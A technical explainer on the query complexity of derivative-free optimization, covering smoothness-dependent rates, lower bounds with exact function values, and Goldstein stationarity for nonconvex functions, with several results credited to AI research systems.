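The hard functions divide the variables into two halves, y and z. Each function is a smoothed maximum of two terms. The first is a quadratic in y with a hidden minimizer. The second is a steep penalty that is small only inside a narrow tube, where z is close to a hidden matrix W times y. Outside the tube, the penalty masks the quadratic, so a method has to learn enough of the roughly d² entries of W to enter the tube before it can find the minimizer efficiently. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under the authors' guidance.

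When gradients are noisy, linear functions are as hard to optimize as any convex Lipschitz function, up to a constant factor. This is not true when each function value has independent noise, because curvature can hide information from the method.

### Does more smoothness lower the power of d?

Smoother functions allow longer probes, which raises the question of whether enough smoothness would reduce the factor d². For a whole number β, a function has smoothness of order β if its derivatives of order β − 1 are Lipschitz, so β = 2 means that the gradient is Lipschitz and β = 3 means that the Hessian is. Researchers often measure these derivatives by the operator norm, which is the largest value a derivative takes on unit vectors.

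A method can use higher smoothness by combining probes of different lengths so that their biases cancel. For β = 4, let D(r) = f(x + rs) − f(x − rs). The estimator

ĝ = (d/(6μ)) (8D(μ/2) − D(μ)) s

uses four values. The main bias of a symmetric estimate is proportional to the square of the probe length, so halving the probe reduces it to a quarter. This estimator takes 4/3 of the short-probe estimate and subtracts 1/3 of the long-probe estimate, which removes the main bias exactly. The remaining bias is at most μ³/12 if the third derivatives have Lipschitz constant one.

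For general β, the bias is of order μ^(β−1), while noise still contributes order d²/μ² to the second moment. In a strongly convex problem, the squared bias adds to the final error, and the noise term averages out in proportion to 1/T. With the other constants fixed, the error is of order

μ^(2β−2) + d²/(μ²T).

The two terms balance when μ is of order (d²/T)^(1/(2β)), which gives a cost of order

d² ε^(−β/(β−1)).

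As β increases, the power of 1/ε falls from 2 towards 1, the power for quadratic functions. The factor d² stays the same throughout.

Akhavan and colleagues proved this upper bound in 2024, but their lower bound had d^(β/(β−1)) in place of d². For β = 3 and a million variables, the two bounds differed by a factor of 1,000. As β grew, the gap approached a factor of d, so a better method might still have benefited much more from smoothness.

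In October 2026, two groups independently proved that order d²ε^(−β/(β−1)) queries are necessary and sufficient for every fixed β above 2 (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*; Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026, *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*). Zhang and colleagues report that an AI research system did nearly all the work on their paper, including an audit backed by the proof checker Lean.

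### A hidden tilt inside one ball

Both proofs use nearly the same hard functions. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each function is a quadratic bowl with a slight tilt near its centre:

f(x) = ‖x‖² − aρ^(β−1) ⟨v, x⟩/√d · χ(‖x‖²/ρ²).

Here v is a hidden vector of d signs, a is a small constant and ρ is the radius of the ball that contains the tilt. The cutoff χ equals one within ρ/2 of the origin and falls smoothly to zero at distance ρ. All the functions are the same outside the ball, so queries there give no information about v.

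The minimizer is aρ^(β−1)v/(2√d). Flipping v_j changes the value at x by at most 2aρ^(β−1)|x_j|/√d. Since ‖x‖ is at most ρ wherever the tilt exists, the squares of these changes, added over all d signs, are at most

4a²ρ^(2β)/d.

As with shared-noise pairs, this total limits the information one query gives about all the signs together. After T queries with unit noise, the average information per sign is at most of order Tρ^(2β)/d². One factor of d comes from dividing the tilt among d coordinates, and the other from averaging the information over d signs. Until T reaches order d²/ρ^(2β), a constant fraction of the signs remain uncertain and the error is of order ρ^(2β−2). Setting this error equal to ε gives the lower bound on T.

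Earlier hard functions were sums of one-variable functions, so a query could place every coordinate where its sign was easiest to detect. Inside a single ball, moving far along one coordinate leaves less room to move along the others. Zhang and colleagues note that the lower power d^(β/(β−1)) is correct for sums of one-variable functions, so a method can benefit from using this structure when it is known.

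The bound also implies that, with unit noise and the other constants fixed, the worst-case error does not begin to fall until the number of queries T reaches order d², which is 10¹² for a million variables.

### A stronger smoothness condition

The power of d falls if the smoothness assumption also limits how much the function can change in many directions at once. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of a derivative is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix such as the Hessian, it is also called the Frobenius norm. It is never smaller than the operator norm, so a bound on it is a stronger assumption than the same bound on the operator norm.

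*Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization under Strongly Convexity and Lipschitz Hessian* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal cost for β = 3 under this condition. When T is large, the minimax error is of order d/T^(2/3), so the cost is of order d^(3/2)/ε^(3/2).

The improvement comes from the bias of the symmetric estimator. This bias depends on how quickly the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in d perpendicular directions, changes from point to point. Suppose the Hessian has Lipschitz constant L₂. In operator norm, all d curvatures may change at rate L₂ together, so the trace can change at rate dL₂. In Frobenius norm, the squares of those rates must add up to at most L₂², which limits the trace to a rate of √d·L₂. The resulting bound on the bias is

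√d·L₂μ²/(2(d + 2)),

about √d times smaller than in the operator-norm case. Since the bias grows as μ², the probe can be d^(1/4) times longer for the same bias. The noise term d²σ²/(2μ²) is then √d times smaller, which reduces d² to d^(3/2).

Having more derivatives doesn't always reduce the cost further. Loginov and colleagues found the optimal power of d for every β above 2. For β = 4, the bias is again about √d times smaller, but it grows as μ³. The probe can therefore be only d^(1/6) times longer, which reduces the noise term by d^(1/3) and gives a cost proportional to d^(5/3). For β = 5, they found d^(3/2) again, because averaging over directions reduces the bias by a factor of d.

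The next table gives the order of the cost for strongly convex functions, with all other constants fixed. The example sets d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 and ignores constants.

| β | Queries, operator norm | Example | Queries, Hilbert–Schmidt norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d²/ε² | 10 billion | — |
| 3 | d²/ε^(3/2) | 1 billion | d^(3/2)/ε^(3/2) |
| 4 | d²/ε^(4/3) | 464 million | d^(5/3)/ε^(4/3) |
| 5 | d²/ε^(5/4) | 316 million | d^(3/2)/ε^(5/4) |

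Loginov and colleagues also showed that a method can make most of these queries in parallel. Their accelerated method needs order √(L/λ) log(1/ε) successive rounds, the same order as Nesterov's accelerated method with exact gradients, but this doesn't reduce the total number of queries.

Changing the geometry can reduce the growth in cost from d² to nearly linear in d. For convex functions on the ℓ1 ball, with smoothness measured in the matching norm, a version of mirror descent has a cost that grows as d log²(2d) for fixed ε. With a million variables, this factor is about 210 million, compared with 10¹² for d².

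## Does the factor d remain when function values are exact?

If a classifier always returns the same scores for the same image, there is no noise, so the lower bounds for noisy feedback don't apply. The linear functions used to prove the bound for noisy pairs become easy to optimize, since d + 1 exact values determine them.

A single exact value can also contain a lot of information. Suppose f is linear and all its slopes are whole numbers from 0 to 9. A query at the point (0.1, 0.01, 0.001, …) returns a number whose decimal digits are the slopes, so one value reveals all d of them. Double-precision arithmetic would keep only about 16 digits, but the theory sets no limit on the number of digits. A proof of a lower bound for exact values therefore can't rely on a limit to how much information each value contains.

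Until 2026, nobody had ruled out a method that used exact function values to avoid most of the factor d. New lower bounds rule out such a method for convex Lipschitz functions, up to logarithmic factors. For smooth convex functions, the question is only partly settled.

These lower bounds also apply when the values are rounded or have random noise added. Such values can't make the problem easier, because a method that receives exact values can round them or add the noise itself.

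### Two upper bounds

Suppose f is convex and 1-Lipschitz on the unit ball, so that G = R = 1. (For other values, ε/(GR) takes the place of ε.) Shamir's symmetric two-point method then needs on the order of d/ε² queries.

Protasov published a deterministic method in 1996 that needs on the order of

d² log(d + 1) log(1/ε)

queries. This cost grows faster with d but only logarithmically in 1/ε. Lee, Sidford and Vempala described a randomized method in 2018 that also needs about d² queries, up to logarithmic factors. It works even if the method can only test whether a point belongs to the allowed region, and its other computations take about d³ arithmetic operations.

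If we ignore constants and logarithms, Shamir's bound of d/ε² equals Protasov's bound of d² at ε = 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a million variables. With the logarithms included, the two are equal at about ε = 0.00009. Shamir's bound is better for larger errors and Protasov's for smaller ones.

Which first-order method is better also depends on the accuracy ε. Subgradient descent needs 1/ε² steps, while the center-of-gravity method needs about d log(1/ε) gradients. Up to logarithms, the better of the two needs min(d, 1/ε²) gradients, and the better value-only method needs d · min(d, 1/ε²) queries, which is d times as many at every accuracy.

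The lower bounds were much weaker. Braun and colleagues had proved in 2017 that randomized methods need at least order min(d, 1/ε²) queries. Their result covers every kind of feedback that depends only on the function near the queried point. This includes gradients, so the result can't show that methods need more queries with function values alone than with gradients. It left a gap of a factor d between the upper and lower bounds.

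The argument with a randomly oriented linear function also works without noise. It gives a lower bound of d/4 queries for any error below 1/2, which is better for moderate errors but doesn't grow as ε shrinks. With a million variables and ε = 0.01, Braun and colleagues' bound is of order 10,000 queries and the linear argument gives 250,000, while Shamir's method needs on the order of 10 billion.

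### The lower bound for randomized methods

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues closed this gap up to logarithmic factors. They proved that every randomized method needs at least

c · d · min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

queries to reach error ε with probability at least one half on every function in the class. The method may choose each query based on all earlier answers and may do unlimited computation in between. Their functions have a Lipschitz constant of 2, which only changes the constant c.

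The bound holds for all d above some d₀ and all ε below some ε₀. The three numbers c, d₀ and ε₀ don't depend on the problem, but the paper doesn't specify them. So the theorem shows how the number of queries grows, but it doesn't guarantee a specific number for a given d. The table sets all constants to one and uses a million variables.

| ε | Gradients, best first-order method | Queries, lower bound | Queries, Shamir | Queries, Protasov |
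|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 64 trillion |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 72 billion | 1 trillion | 95 trillion |
| 0.00001 | 12 million | 72 billion | 10,000 trillion | 160 trillion |

Once ε falls below 1/√d, the lower bound stays at order d²/log d. The exponent 2 is correct, because Protasov's method reaches any smaller error with about d² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

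### A maximum of hidden linear functions

The hard functions in the proof have the form

f(x) = max(⟨a₁, x⟩, …, ⟨a_k, x⟩),

where a₁, …, a_k are hidden random vectors. Each entry is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/d, so each vector has a length of about one. (The proof discards the rare vectors longer than two.) The number k sets the accuracy at which the function is hard, and the proof chooses it as a small multiple of min(d, 1/ε²).

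In high dimension, random vectors are almost perpendicular when there are far fewer of them than dimensions. For simplicity, suppose the a_i are exactly perpendicular and have length one. Their sum s = a₁ + … + a_k then has length √k. At x = −s/√k, every inner product ⟨a_i, x⟩ equals −1/√k, so f is also −1/√k.

No point in the ball has a lower value. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so

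f(x) ≥ ⟨s, x⟩/k

for every x, and the right-hand side is at least −√k/k = −1/√k. The same inequality shows that a good answer has to point roughly in the direction of −s. To get even halfway down, to −1/(2√k), the cosine of the angle between x and −s must be at least one half.

Finding most of the hidden vectors isn't enough. With k = 100, the minimum is −0.1, but if x moves against 99 of the vectors and stays perpendicular to the last one, f(x) is still 0, the same as at the starting point in the centre of the ball.

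Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the actual random vectors, the minimum is at most −1/(4√k) with probability at least 7/8 if k is at most d/16 and d is large enough. The lower bound stops growing at about d² because of this limit on k.

### How much does one exact value reveal?

A query at x returns only the largest of the k inner products. This value is the exact component of one hidden vector along x and an upper bound on the components of the others, but the query doesn't reveal which vector it belongs to.

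The proof makes the method's task easier by also revealing which vector produced the maximum, so any lower bound for this easier problem also holds for the original. The extra information also simplifies the analysis. Each answer implies that the vector that produced the maximum lies on a known hyperplane and that each of the others lies on one side of a hyperplane. Because each condition involves only one vector, the hidden vectors remain independent of each other given all the answers.

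The method's best estimate of s is the average of s over all functions that agree with the answers so far, weighted by their probability. The proof measures progress by the squared length of this estimate, which is 0 before any query and would be about k if the answers determined s exactly.

For the first query, with k = 100, d = 10,000 and x of length one, the 100 inner products are independent normal variables with standard deviation 0.01, and the largest averages about 0.025. Learning this value raises the estimate of one vector's component along x by about 0.025 and slightly lowers the estimates for the other 99, since their inner products are below the maximum. The net change in the guess of s has an expected squared length of only about 0.00066, compared with a target of 100.

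A gradient at the same point would equal one of the hidden vectors, which has a squared length of about one. That is about 1,500 times the progress the function value provides.

The general pattern is the same. The largest of k normal variables is typically about √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 1/√d, so the squared change is of order (log k)/d.

Later queries are harder to analyze. By then, the earlier answers have cut the possible positions of each hidden vector down to slices and half-spaces. Learning a vector's component along x can then also change the guess in other directions. Zhang and colleagues' main technical theorem shows that the expected squared change is still at most

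C log(ek)/d

for some constant C, where e ≈ 2.718. It relies on the fact that cutting a Gaussian distribution down to a convex set never makes it more spread out in any direction.

These changes add up in a simple way. If a change in the guess were predictable, the guess would already include it, so successive changes are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add. After T queries, the squared length of the guess is on average at most CT log(ek)/d. It stays well below k unless T is at least of order

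dk/log(ek).

### From a poor guess to a large error

We still need to show that the method can't find a good point by luck. Let x̂ be the point it returns, and split s into the best guess and the unknown part. The guess is short, so its inner product with x̂ is small. The unknown part may be long, but the answers give no information about its direction, so its component along x̂ averages zero and is typically no larger than √(k/d), far below the roughly √k that a good point requires.

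The inequality f(x) ≥ ⟨s, x⟩/k then implies that f(x̂) can be no more than slightly below zero, while the minimum is at most −1/(4√k). So with too few queries, the error is at least 7/(32√k) with probability at least 3/4.

This argument extends to randomized methods by Yao's principle, because it draws the function at random from a fixed distribution. A randomized method is a random choice among deterministic ones. If every deterministic method fails on at least three quarters of the random functions, then a randomized method fails with probability at least three quarters, averaged over the functions. So there is at least one function on which it fails with at least that probability.

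The final bound is intuitive because the function has kd unknown coefficients and the method needs about one query for each, up to a logarithmic factor. A first-order method can obtain d coefficients at a time. The decimal trick from the start of this section can't recover the coefficients from one value here, because they are random real numbers instead of single digits. Taking the maximum matters because each value of f comes from only one of the k linear functions. If each query returned their sum instead, d values would be enough to determine s.

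### A deterministic bound with explicit constants

Also in July 2026, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) independently proved that deterministic methods need at least order d²/log(d + 1) queries to reach an error of 10⁻⁷/√d. The hard functions are again maxima of linear functions, but the proof uses an adversary instead of a random distribution.

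Let d be even and m = d/2, and split the variables into two halves, x and z. The functions are

f(x, z) = max over i of (x_i/2 + ⟨w_i, z⟩), for i = 1, …, m,

where w₁, …, w_m are short hidden vectors. The adversary doesn't choose these vectors in advance. For each i, it keeps a convex set of vectors that are still possible. Any choice of one vector from each set must give a function that agrees with every answer so far.

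When the method makes a query, the adversary usually picks an answer near the top of the range that one of the hidden vectors still allows. The set of remaining candidates for that vector shrinks to a slice and loses one dimension. Because the answer is high, the other vectors' sets each lose at most a fraction 1/(4m) of their volume. Some queries don't reduce the dimension of any set.

The m sets start with m dimensions each, or m² in total, and each query removes at most one dimension. Accounting for the lost volume as well weakens the bound by a logarithmic factor. Even after m²/(100 log(em)) queries, at least half of the sets are still large and have at least 96 percent of their dimensions. The adversary can then choose two functions that agree with every answer but have minimizers more than 1/600 apart. A deterministic method returns the same point for both, so its error on at least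 one exceeds 10⁻⁷/√d.

With a million variables, the formula m²/(100 log(em)) gives about 177 million queries for an error of 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 variables, it gives only 346, which is fewer than the number of variables. With these constants, the bound is therefore useful only in high dimension.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is more general than Kerger's because it covers randomized methods and also applies to larger errors, where the number of function evaluations needed is of order d/ε². Kerger's construction depends on knowing how the method will respond to each answer, so the resulting function may be easy for a method that makes random choices. Kerger's result has the advantage of explicit constants.

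Kerger also extended the bound to problems with n additional variables that must be either 0 or 1. Solving these problems to an error of order 1/√d takes at least order 2ⁿd²/log(d + 1) queries, even if the method may query fractional values of the extra variables. Running Protasov's method once for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of those variables matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

According to Kerger, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved the problem. Its first proof took 148 minutes and covered errors of order 1/d³. Kerger verified that proof in Lean. A second run of 230 minutes led to the result for errors of order 1/√d.

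### Smooth convex functions

The functions in both proofs have kinks, and Kerger left open whether smooth functions can also require more than order d queries. In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues answered this question for deterministic methods in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*. An AI research system did nearly all of the work.

Their upper bound combines coordinate finite differences with an accelerated gradient method. If the method may query a ball of radius R and the minimizer lies within R/2 of the centre, it needs at most

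(d + 1) · ⌈2√(LR²/ε)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is at most 6d√(LR²/ε), the same order as for Nesterov's accelerated random method. For L = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, it amounts to 40,040 queries. The theorem for Nesterov's method gives about 212,000 for a minimizer at the same maximum distance from the start.

For large d and ε below a small constant times LR², the lower bound is

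c · d · min(√(LR²/ε), (d/log(ed))^(1/3)).

The lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant as long as ε is at least LR²(log(ed)/d)^(2/3). For a million variables and LR² = 1, this covers errors down to about 0.0006. In this range, no deterministic method can use exact values much more efficiently than one that uses d + 1 of them for each gradient. The constant c is again unspecified.

The proof resembles Nesterov's lower bound for gradient methods, in which each gradient reveals at most one more link of a chain. Here the chain consists of m hidden perpendicular directions. If y_i is the position of a point along direction i, the function starts as

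max over i of (y_i − 8ρi),

where ρ is a small number. The later terms start lower, so they don't determine the maximum until the method has moved far enough along the earlier directions. Wu and colleagues then round off the kinks.

Ordinary smoothing could spoil the construction, because each value would include small contributions from many terms, and even tiny contributions can be detected in an exact value. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by smoothing with the Moreau envelope. If the positions along direction j and all later directions stay between −ρ and ρ, the value doesn't depend on any direction after j.

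The adversary can therefore postpone choosing each direction. It answers each block of d/4 queries using only the directions it has already chosen. Those queries span at most d/4 dimensions, which leaves room for a new direction perpendicular to all of them. Uncovering each link of the chain takes about d/4 function values, whereas a gradient method can do it with one gradient. After fewer than dm/8 queries, the error is still at least LR²/(2¹⁷m²).

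The chain can't be arbitrarily long, because each new direction must also be nearly perpendicular to the queries from earlier blocks. Each of those queries must have a component along the new direction smaller than ρ, which is of order R/m^(3/2). In d dimensions, the smallest bound the proof can guarantee for all these components at once is about R√(log(ed)/d). The construction therefore needs m³ log(ed) to be at most of order d.

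This leaves a gap between the bounds for very small errors. As the error shrinks, the lower bound stops growing at order d^(4/3)/log^(1/3)(ed), while the upper bound keeps growing to about d², where Protasov's method gives a better bound. For a million variables, ignoring constants and the logarithms in Protasov's bound, the lower bound is 41 million queries and the upper bound is a trillion.

The lower bound also applies to strongly convex functions, because the hard functions are λ-strongly convex with λ = L/(4096m²). Substituting for m shows that a deterministic method needs at least d√(L/λ)/512 queries to get the error below λR²/32. Accelerated gradient descent needs about √(L/λ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, so the factor d appears here too. Because m is limited, this bound holds only when L/λ is at most of order (d/log(ed))^(2/3).

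Wu and colleagues leave open the cases of randomized methods and methods that may query outside the ball. An example shows that randomized methods need at least order d queries. Take f(x) = L‖x‖²/2 − ⟨g, x⟩, where g has length LR and a random direction, so the minimizer g/L is at distance R from the origin. The quadratic term is known, so each exact value reveals one component of g. After q queries, the expected error is at least (1 − q/d)LR²/2, so reducing it below LR²/4 takes at least d/2 queries.

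This example can't yield the other factor, √(LR²/ε), because d values determine g completely. A more general quadratic function has more coefficients, but (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 exact values are enough to determine it. For 1,000 variables, that is 501,501 queries, however small ε is.

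## Does the factor d also hold for nonconvex functions?

A classifier's scores are not convex in the pixel intensities, and without convexity no method is guaranteed to get near the minimum in a reasonable number of queries. For example, a function may be flat except for one cone-shaped hole of depth 0.1 and radius 0.1, so that G = 1. The unit ball has room for at least 5^d non-overlapping positions of the hole, or about 10⁷⁰ with 100 variables, and each query rules out at most one of them. Gradients don't help, because they are zero outside the hole.

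Theorems for nonconvex functions therefore bound the cost of finding a point where the gradient is small. This cost again includes the factor d, and lower bounds from October 2026 show that the factor is unavoidable in high dimension.

### Small gradients instead of small errors

From here on, ε is the upper bound on the length of the gradient at the returned point, and Δ is the starting value f(x₀) minus the lowest value of f.

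The one-step inequality for smooth functions did not use convexity, so with exact directional derivatives each step still lowers f on average by at least ‖∇f(x_k)‖²/(2(d + 2)L). The function can fall by at most Δ in total. Summing over k steps shows that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the visited points, is at most 2(d + 2)LΔ/k in expectation. It drops to ε² after

2(d + 2)LΔ/ε²

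steps. The same argument gives 2LΔ/ε² steps for gradient descent, so the ratio is d + 2. For L = Δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, gradient descent needs 200 steps and the random method 200,400. Nesterov proved the version for finite differences in 2011. It also takes order dLΔ/ε² steps, with a smoothing radius of order ε/(dL).

For convex functions, the method could return the average of the points it visited. For nonconvex functions, that average may lie on a hill between two valleys, so the method returns one visited point chosen at random.

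Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, extended the result to shared-noise pairs. Let σ² bound the mean squared distance between a sample's gradient and the true gradient. If every sample is L-smooth, their method needs on the order of

dLΔ/ε² + dσ²LΔ/ε⁴

pairs. Their paper states the second term as d/ε² because there ε limits the squared length of the gradient. With L = Δ = σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the noise term is about 10 million and the other term about 100,000, ignoring constants. Both terms are d times larger than for the corresponding method with noisy gradients.

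The method uses only function values, so it doesn't identify which visited point has the smallest gradient. To make failure less likely, Ghadimi and Lan run it several times and use additional queries to estimate the gradient at the point each run returns.

### Goldstein stationary points

Many neural networks also have kinks, and a method then can't be expected to find a point with a small gradient. The slope of |x| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so a method would have to hit the minimizer exactly. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Lin, Zheng and Jordan, 2022) reviews two negative results. For small ε, no method can guarantee finding a point with a generalized gradient shorter than ε in finitely many steps. Getting within a small distance δ of such a point can take a number of queries exponential in d.

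The usual goal is weaker still. A point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of gradients at points within distance δ of x has length at most ε. (At a kink, limits of nearby gradients replace the gradient.) For the function |x|, the point 0.05 qualifies with δ = 0.1 because the slopes −1 and 1 both occur within that distance and average to zero.

If f is L-smooth, the gradient at any point within distance δ of x differs from the gradient at x by at most Lδ. The gradient at a Goldstein stationary point therefore has length at most ε + Lδ, so when δ is small, the point is also approximately stationary in the ordinary sense.

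Goldstein showed in 1977 that if g, the shortest of the averages at x, is not zero, moving a distance δ against g lowers f by at least δ‖g‖. A method can therefore make at most Δ/(δε) such moves before it reaches a stationary point. Approximating g well enough for each move takes on the order of G²/ε² gradients, so the total is of order G²Δ/(δε³). The best randomized first-order methods whose bounds do not contain d use this many gradients.

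### From d³ to d

Nesterov gave the first bound for nonconvex functions with kinks in 2011. The goal there was a small gradient of the smoothed function f_μ, with f_μ within a of the original function. The number of steps was of order

d³G⁵R/(aε⁴).

The factor d³ comes from two constants in the step count. For any method that follows random estimates of the gradient of f_μ, let S bound the second moment of the estimates and let M be the smoothness constant of f_μ. Repeating the descent argument with the best fixed step size gives 2MSΔ/ε⁴ steps. With Nesterov's one-sided estimator, S contributes a factor of d². M is of order √d·G/μ, and Gaussian smoothing requires μ = a/(G√d), so M is of order dG²/a and contributes the remaining factor of d.

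Lin and colleagues averaged f over a ball of radius δ and used Shamir's symmetric estimator, for which S is only of order dG². The gradient of this average is an average of gradients of f within distance δ, so a point where this gradient is small is Goldstein stationary for f. Nesterov's analysis lacked this connection. The product MS is now of order d^(3/2), and the cost is of order d^(3/2)G³Δ/(δε⁴) when δG is at most Δ.

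Chen, Xu and Luo (2023) improved the power of ε in *Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*. Their method only occasionally computes an accurate gradient estimate from a large batch. In between, it estimates how much the gradient has changed since the previous point, using the same samples and directions at both points. The change is small when the step is short, so small batches are enough.

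Kornowski and Shamir (2023), in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, reduced the factor from d^(3/2) to d, refuting the suspicion of Lin and colleagues that functions with kinks were intrinsically harder. The larger factor had seemed hard to avoid because an estimator that uses a fixed number of values has a variance of order d, and every efficient smoothing technique leaves a smoothness constant M of order at least √d. Kornowski and Shamir look for a Goldstein stationary point of the smoothed function instead of a point where its gradient is small. If the smoothing radius is ρ and the Goldstein radius is ν, such a point is also Goldstein stationary for f with radius ρ + ν. The smoothed function is still G-Lipschitz, so a first-order method whose complexity depends on G and not on M avoids the extra √d.

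The first-order method moves from x to x + v and queries the gradient at a random point on the segment between them. On average, the inner product of v with this gradient exactly equals the change in the function, so the analysis doesn't need smoothness to bound the error of a linear approximation. The method limits the length of each move, divides its query points into short consecutive groups, and returns the average of the points in a randomly chosen group. The points in a group are close together, so the average of their gradients is one that the Goldstein criterion allows.

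The table sets G = Δ = 1, δ = ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000 in the example and ignores constants.

| Method | Cost for a Goldstein stationary point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, best bound without d | G²Δ/(δε³) | 10,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | d^(3/2)G³Δ/(δε⁴) | 3.2 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | d^(3/2)G²Δ/(δε³) | 320 million |
| Kornowski and Shamir | dG²Δ/(δε³) | 10 million |

Kornowski and Shamir's method can also average about d pairs per update. The number of updates then no longer depends on d, but the total number of queries remains of the same order.

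### The lower bounds of October 2026

Researchers already knew that the number of function evaluations must grow in proportion to d, and that it must grow as 1/ε⁴ for smooth functions with noise. Together, these bounds only imply that the number is at least the larger of d and 1/ε⁴. They don't rule out a method that learns the useful directions once, with on the order of d evaluations, and reuses them for the rest of the run. Kornowski and Shamir pointed out this gap and conjectured that the number must grow as the product, d/ε⁴.

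Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*, proved a lower bound of order dG²Δ/(δε³) for methods that must stay inside a ball of radius proportional to Δ/ε. Here G² bounds the mean square of the samples' Lipschitz constants. The bound applies to randomized methods that succeed with probability at least one half, even if they can query an old sample at any number of new points. It requires ε to be at most a small multiple of G, Δ to be at least a constant times δε, and d to be at least a constant times 1 + log(2 + ΔG²/(δε³)). An AI research system did nearly all of the work.

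The lower bound uses functions that slope steadily downward across the ball, with a series of separate bumps. Each bump gives noisy information about the direction to the next, and the last creates a stationary point. Outside the ball, the functions keep decreasing without limit. The upper bounds assume a finite Δ over the whole space, so the two results do not cover quite the same functions.

Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, removed the restriction to a ball. Let f be L-smooth and B = min(LΔ, G²). If ε² is at most a small multiple of B and

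d ≥ C(B/ε²) log(2 + BG²/ε⁴),

then every method that succeeds with probability at least two thirds needs at least order

dG²B/ε⁴

queries in expectation on some problem in the class. Methods may again reuse samples, and may query and return any point in space. For LΔ ≤ G² the bound is dG²LΔ/ε⁴. Setting L = ε/δ turns it into dG²Δ/(δε³) for Goldstein stationarity, as long as Δε/δ ≤ G². Both match Kornowski and Shamir's upper bound up to constants.

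The proof uses a function with a hidden chain of about B/ε² directions, and a method must find each one before it can get any information about the next. Finding one takes on the order of dG²/ε² noisy values, and multiplying the two counts gives the bound. Reusing samples could have broken this construction if the noise in a sample were linear in the query point. A method could then evaluate the sample at three equally spaced points and subtract twice the middle value from the sum of the outer two, which would cancel the noise but not the hidden part of the function, because that part is curved. Xia and Yuan therefore give the noise the same kind of curvature as the hidden part, so any combination of queries that cancels the noise also cancels the information about the hidden part.

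The theorem applies only when d is very large. With G = L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, d must be at least 184,000 times the unspecified constant C. For ε = 0.001, the minimum is about 28 million times C. The ball result holds for much smaller d because its condition on d is only logarithmic.

When function values are exact rather than noisy, even randomized methods need at least order dB/ε² queries on smooth functions, under nearly the same conditions. For LΔ ≤ G², this lower bound is dLΔ/ε², which matches Nesterov's upper bound up to a constant factor.

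| Goal and feedback | Best upper bound | Lower bound for any method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient, exact values | dLΔ/ε² | dLΔ/ε² | constant |
| Small gradient, shared-noise pairs | dG²LΔ/ε⁴ | dG²LΔ/ε⁴ | constant |
| Goldstein, shared-noise pairs | dG²Δ/(δε³) | dG²Δ/(δε³) | constant |
| Goldstein, exact values | dG²Δ/(δε³) | dΔ/(δε) | G²/ε² |

These entries hold when d is large enough and LΔ ≤ G², or Δε/δ ≤ G² for Goldstein stationarity. For noisy values, Xia and Yuan's lower bound grows linearly over a wider range of Δ. Beyond that range it grows only logarithmically, while the upper bound keeps growing linearly.

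The last row has the largest gap, a factor of 10,000 for G = 1 and ε = 0.01. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives some reason to think the upper bound is closer to the truth. It proves that first-order methods that move only along coordinates revealed by earlier gradients need order G²Δ/(δε³) queries, even with exact gradients. Methods that probe random directions don't satisfy this condition, so the result does not close the gap.

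### Methods that make no random choices

For smooth functions, a deterministic method that estimates every partial derivative does about as well as random directions. With kinks and without convexity, it can do exponentially worse. Kornowski (2026), in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that a deterministic method needs more than

(G/(32ε))^(d/2)

queries to guarantee a Goldstein stationary point, even if each query returns the gradient as well as the value. The theorem holds for δ < Δ/G, ε < G/32 and d ≥ 2 log₂(G/(8ε)). With G = 1, ε = 0.01 and only 100 variables, the bound is about 5 × 10²⁴. For δ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, Kornowski and Shamir's randomized method needs on the order of a billion function values.

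In the proof, an adversary answers every query with the value zero and the same slope. All of a deterministic method's queries are then predictable, so the adversary can choose the function afterwards. The adversary needs a direction that is not too closely aligned with the line between any two query points, and such a direction exists unless the number of queries is exponential in d. The function slopes downward along that direction, but every query returned the value zero. *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (2026) independently proved an exponential lower bound.

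Kornowski compares this with numerical integration. Averaging a function over a high-dimensional region takes exponentially many evaluations at fixed points, but a moderate number of random points gives a good estimate. The random directions in a two-point estimator are therefore essential for this class of functions.

### Stationary points and misclassified images

An attacker wants to push f below zero, where f is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. A stationary point may be a local minimum, a saddle point or a plateau where f is still positive, so the classifier predicts the correct label.

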